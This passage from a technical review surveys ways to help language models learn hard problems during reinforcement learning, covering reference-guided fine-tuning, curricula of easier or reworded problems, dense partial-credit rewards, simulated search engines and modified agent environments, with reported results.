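Training a model to imitate written solutions gives mixed results. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on complete human solutions and got a success rate of only 2.0% on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, had more success. They showed the model part of a solution as a hint, asked it to reason from the beginning in its own words, and fine-tuned it on the correct results, along with correct answers it had found unaided. Reinforcement learning then progressed faster and reached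 higher accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions worked much worse in their experiments too.

### What could reconcile the two studies

Prakash and Buvanesh found that easy problems were necessary, while Qu and colleagues found them harmful. The findings differ partly because training on hard problems alone achieved nothing in the star graphs, so adding easy graphs could only help. The untrained model could occasionally solve the hard mathematics problems, succeeding in 0.6% of single attempts when retested, and this was enough for training on them alone to reach 13.6%. With 256 easy problems added, the model reached 8.2%, which was far better than before training but worse than without them.

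The studies also differed in how similar their problems were. The same procedure solves every star graph: follow a branch to its end and, if it is the wrong one, go back and try another. Two mathematics problems may need entirely different methods. Similarity also mattered within each study, since models learned the wrong habits from some easy graphs, and related mathematics problems did less harm than unrelated ones. An easy problem seems to help when it requires the skill that the hard problem needs and the model can already solve it sometimes.

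Neither study tests this explanation directly. A suitable experiment would use star graphs that the model solves only rarely, and compare adding easier graphs with adding unrelated easy tasks.

### When partial credit works

Clay and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for changing the reward. In one task, the model had to produce a particular film quotation. The sparse reward paid only for answers that contained the exact quotation, minus a penalty for extra text. The dense reward gave credit for similarity:

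reward = 1 − D/n

Here D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer text.

The second task was a single competition problem, to count the pairs of integers (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). Setting each factor to zero gives 67 and 51 pairs, with one pair in common, so the answer is 117. Another language model awarded partial credit for five steps of this solution. The table gives success rates in per cent.

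| Model and task | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |

These rewards come from comparing unsuccessful answers directly, so a group of eight wrong answers can still produce an update. The step rewards in the star-graph study depended on some completions succeeding.

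But partial credit did not help the models that never produced the target. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero with both rewards, as did models first trained to avoid the correct result. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the original model. Their successful examples started at about 0.5% and 4%, so they show this for rare behaviour but not for behaviour that is absent.

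The design of the partial credit also mattered. The five steps earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, because with equal amounts the model might have completed three steps and stopped. One model trained to avoid the answer 117 reached an average reward of about 0.6 without ever giving that answer. A reward of 0.6 is both the total for all five steps and the credit for the near miss 118, so the model may have settled in a local optimum just short of the solution.

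Both rewards required the designer to know the correct result in detail. For the quotation, the designer could have fine-tuned the model on the text instead. The model was trained and tested on the same mathematics problem, so the 92.2% doesn't show that it could solve others like it.

### Rewording the same problem

A designer who knows the answer but not the steps can instead make the question easier. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. The easier versions offered four possible answers, ten possible answers, or the correct answer with some digits hidden. The model still had to write out the answer itself. Each problem started in its four-option form and moved to the next harder form whenever the model solved it in at least half of its attempts. The last form was the original problem.

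On a set of problems that both models initially never solved, the success rate rose to 10.1% for Qwen3-4B and 8.6% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training on the original hard problems gave 6.4% and 0%, respectively. The Llama result is clearer because Qwen models sometimes improve even when the rewards are random.

Multiple-choice questions produce successes partly because a model can guess correctly, which makes the reward noisy. Before training, a model answered 33.8% of the four-option questions correctly. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 12% of the answers, and about two in three of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Reinforcing lucky guesses also reinforces the faulty reasoning that led to them.

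This may be one reason a single format was not enough. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers, using only the four-option questions lowered its score on a separate set of hard problems from 15.7% to 14.8%, while using only the hidden-digit questions raised it to 16.2%. Using both formats raised it to 18.4%.

Some of the "hard" problems had no valid solution because they were incomplete, referred to missing figures or came with wrong answers. The researchers kept only problems where the majority answer from a stronger model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the official one, which reduced the collection from 8,922 to 958. This filter probably also removed some valid problems that were too hard for GPT-5.4. Even so, the Llama model scored 32.2% instead of 24.2% on a standard mathematics benchmark after training on the smaller set. A designer should check that an unsolved problem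 can be solved before looking for a remedy.

### Tools that respond differently during training

The transition rule is no longer fixed when a model uses tools. If the model sends a query to a search engine, the environment adds the results to the text, and a designer can change what the search returns.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) replaces the search engine with a language model that writes five short documents for each query. This model sees the question and the correct answer, and receives an instruction to make the documents either useful or noisy. At step i of m, the probability of noisy documents is

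p_start + (p_end − p_start) · (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

with the default settings. Halfway through training, this probability has covered one third of the distance from its starting value to its final value, and after three quarters of training it has covered 61%. The help therefore fades slowly at first and faster later.

This is a true change of dynamics, like the virtual springs that carried an object for a robot hand, and it has the same risk. The best policy may be to trust the first result when documents are reliable, but the agent may need to compare results or search again when they are noisy. The agent also has to cope with any differences between the simulated search engine and a real one.

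Other methods change several parts of the environment at once. In *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents on tasks that require several rounds of tool use, combining a four-stage curriculum with more helpful feedback from the environment and rewards for partial progress. They report that this works with only 400 training problems and no expert demonstrations. The feedback changes the dynamics, but the combined result doesn't show how much this change contributes.

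*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of software between the agent and an existing environment. The layer can change the starting state, the available actions, what the agent observes and how the environment responds, while the original verifier still judges success. In a simulated household, for example, it can hide a mug in a drawer before the agent begins, or block the action "clean" until the agent has picked the mug up. A language model analyzes the agent's attempts, proposes changes that target the agent's weaknesses, and tests them on new attempts.

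The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO in either the original or the modified environments. The table gives its results on new tasks.

| Test | Original environments | Modified environments |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar types (success, %) | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| Household tasks, held-out types (success, %) | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| Online shopping (score) | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| Online shopping (success, %) | 66.0 | 67.4 |

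The gains are modest, and this comparison does not separate changes to the dynamics from changes to the starting state or the observations. Many of the modifications also make tasks harder, so the experiment is not mainly a test of whether changing the environment can help an agent that never succeeds.

An agent can also come to rely on having its actions blocked. In another example from Huang and colleagues, the layer rejects a programmer agent's work until the agent has run the tests. The agent will do well without the layer if it learns to run the tests first, but not if it learns to submit immediately and wait for the rejection. Some changes to tools can stay in place, however. *EnvOpt* (2026) cites a study in which agents that used a command line to read Slack data succeeded more often and at lower cost than agents with a different interface.
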